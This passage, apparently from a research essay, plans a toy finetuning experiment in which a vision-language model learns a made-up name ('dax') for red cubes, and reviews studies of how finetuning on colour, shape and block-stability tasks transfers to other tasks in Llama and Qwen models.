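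Finetuning does not always leave this trace. Minder and colleagues also tested three versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 3B that other researchers had finetuned on medical, food or remote-sensing images, and found almost no trace. They think this may be because the training examples were more varied. However, their agent could send these models only text, so it could not test how they responded to pictures.

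Narrowly finetuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. This is a particular concern for the toy task, whose training data consist of one question, two answers and a few simple objects. A model finetuned on daxes could encode "this is the dax task" at every token, while a model finetuned on hundreds of plant diseases would have no such constant topic.

Finetuning may make the words "dax" and "wug" more probable in general. Comparing their probabilities with each other won't necessarily reveal this, because both may have risen equally. The researcher should also ask the finetuned and original models an ordinary question about unrelated pictures, such as "What is this?", and check whether either word is more probable in the finetuned model.

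She can then finetune another copy with ordinary pictures and questions mixed in, which should mostly remove a general push. If an interaction term remains in the dax grid and the model still uses it, that is better evidence of a joint feature than the narrow run alone provides. The added questions should cover many topics, since training on the names of colours and shapes could strengthen the separate features and change the result.

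### Does the training help with other questions?

The four possible changes should also have different effects on tasks that were not part of the finetuning. A new readout for "dax" should make little difference to them. Stronger colour and shape features should help the model distinguish similar shades, or slightly rounded cubes from ordinary ones. A joint feature should speed up learning a second made-up name for red cubes more than learning a name for blue spheres, with both measured against the original model. A general push should make "dax" appear in unrelated answers.

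*Can Finetuned Vision Language Models Generalize to Different Tasks*, a blog post from April 2025, provides numbers for transfer between colour and shape. Its author rendered 1,000 scenes with three to eight objects, which were cubes, spheres or cylinders in eight colours. He or she then finetuned Llama-3.2 11B on one task at a time, with 1,500 questions per task and the vision encoder frozen. *Can Finetuned Vision Language Models Generalize to Different Tasks* gives these percentages of correct answers on scenes that the model had not seen:

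| Finetuning task | Counting by colour | Counting by shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| Counting objects of a given colour | 91.7 | 63.8 |
| Counting objects of a given shape | 83.0 | 62.2 |
| Naming the colour of one object | 78.3 | 50.4 |
| Naming the shape of one object | 70.9 | 24.0 |
| All eight tasks (12,000 questions) | 92.4 | 75.6 |

Training on colour improved counting by shape about as much as training on shape did. The two scores, 63.8 and 62.2 per cent, differ by only four questions out of 254. A stronger colour feature can't explain this, because colour doesn't help to count cubes. Finetuning must have improved something the two tasks share, such as counting or the way the model answers.

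Learning the answer format probably explains part of the gain. Before finetuning, Llama named an object's colour correctly only 4 per cent of the time, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight colours. Training on colour naming, which involves no counting, also raised accuracy on counting by colour from 22.7 to 78.3 per cent. A dax experiment would have the same problem if the researcher scored the written answers, since an untuned model may give a correct answer in unexpected words.

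Transfer was weaker and less even in the much smaller Qwen2-VL 2B. Training it to count by colour raised its accuracy on that task from 13.9 to 57.9 per cent, but its accuracy at counting by shape rose only from 24.4 to 28.3 per cent. Training it to count by shape transferred better, raising its accuracy at counting by colour from 13.9 to 34.3 per cent. So a model can learn a colour task without gaining much on the matching shape task, and the result may depend on what it could do beforehand.

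In a more careful study, *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) found less transfer. They finetuned Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B on 10,000 pictures of coloured blocks, training adapters in both the encoder and the language model, and averaged the results over three runs. In one task, the model had to judge whether a tower would fall. In the other, it saw a pyramid containing a red block and had to judge whether any other blocks would fall without the red one.

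The original models performed at about chance. After finetuning, the 7B model was right 61 to 91 per cent of the time on new pictures with the same numbers of blocks as in its training. Models trained on towers of two to four blocks also did better than the originals on taller towers, though their accuracy fell as height increased. On photographs of real towers with two to four blocks, the 7B model performed above chance after the same kind of training only for towers of four.

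No model trained on one task did well on the other, although the tasks overlap. For the smallest pyramids, judging what happens without the red block amounts to judging a tower of two blocks. The 7B models could learn both tasks, since those trained on a mixture did well on each with only a small drop in performance.

The answer format can't explain much of the lack of transfer, because Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of scoring free text, and "yes" meant that blocks would fall in both tasks. This makes their test closer to the dax task than the counting experiment is. We would expect no transfer if each kind of training had produced its own readout, but also if it had produced new features specific to towers or to pyramids, and the study didn't examine activations.

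The trouble with real photographs is a reason to test daxes also outside the rendered scenes. If a model calls a rendered red cube a dax but doesn't call a photographed red box one, the researcher should check whether it still reports the box's colour and shape correctly. If it does, the model has connected "dax" to something narrower than its general features for red and cube.
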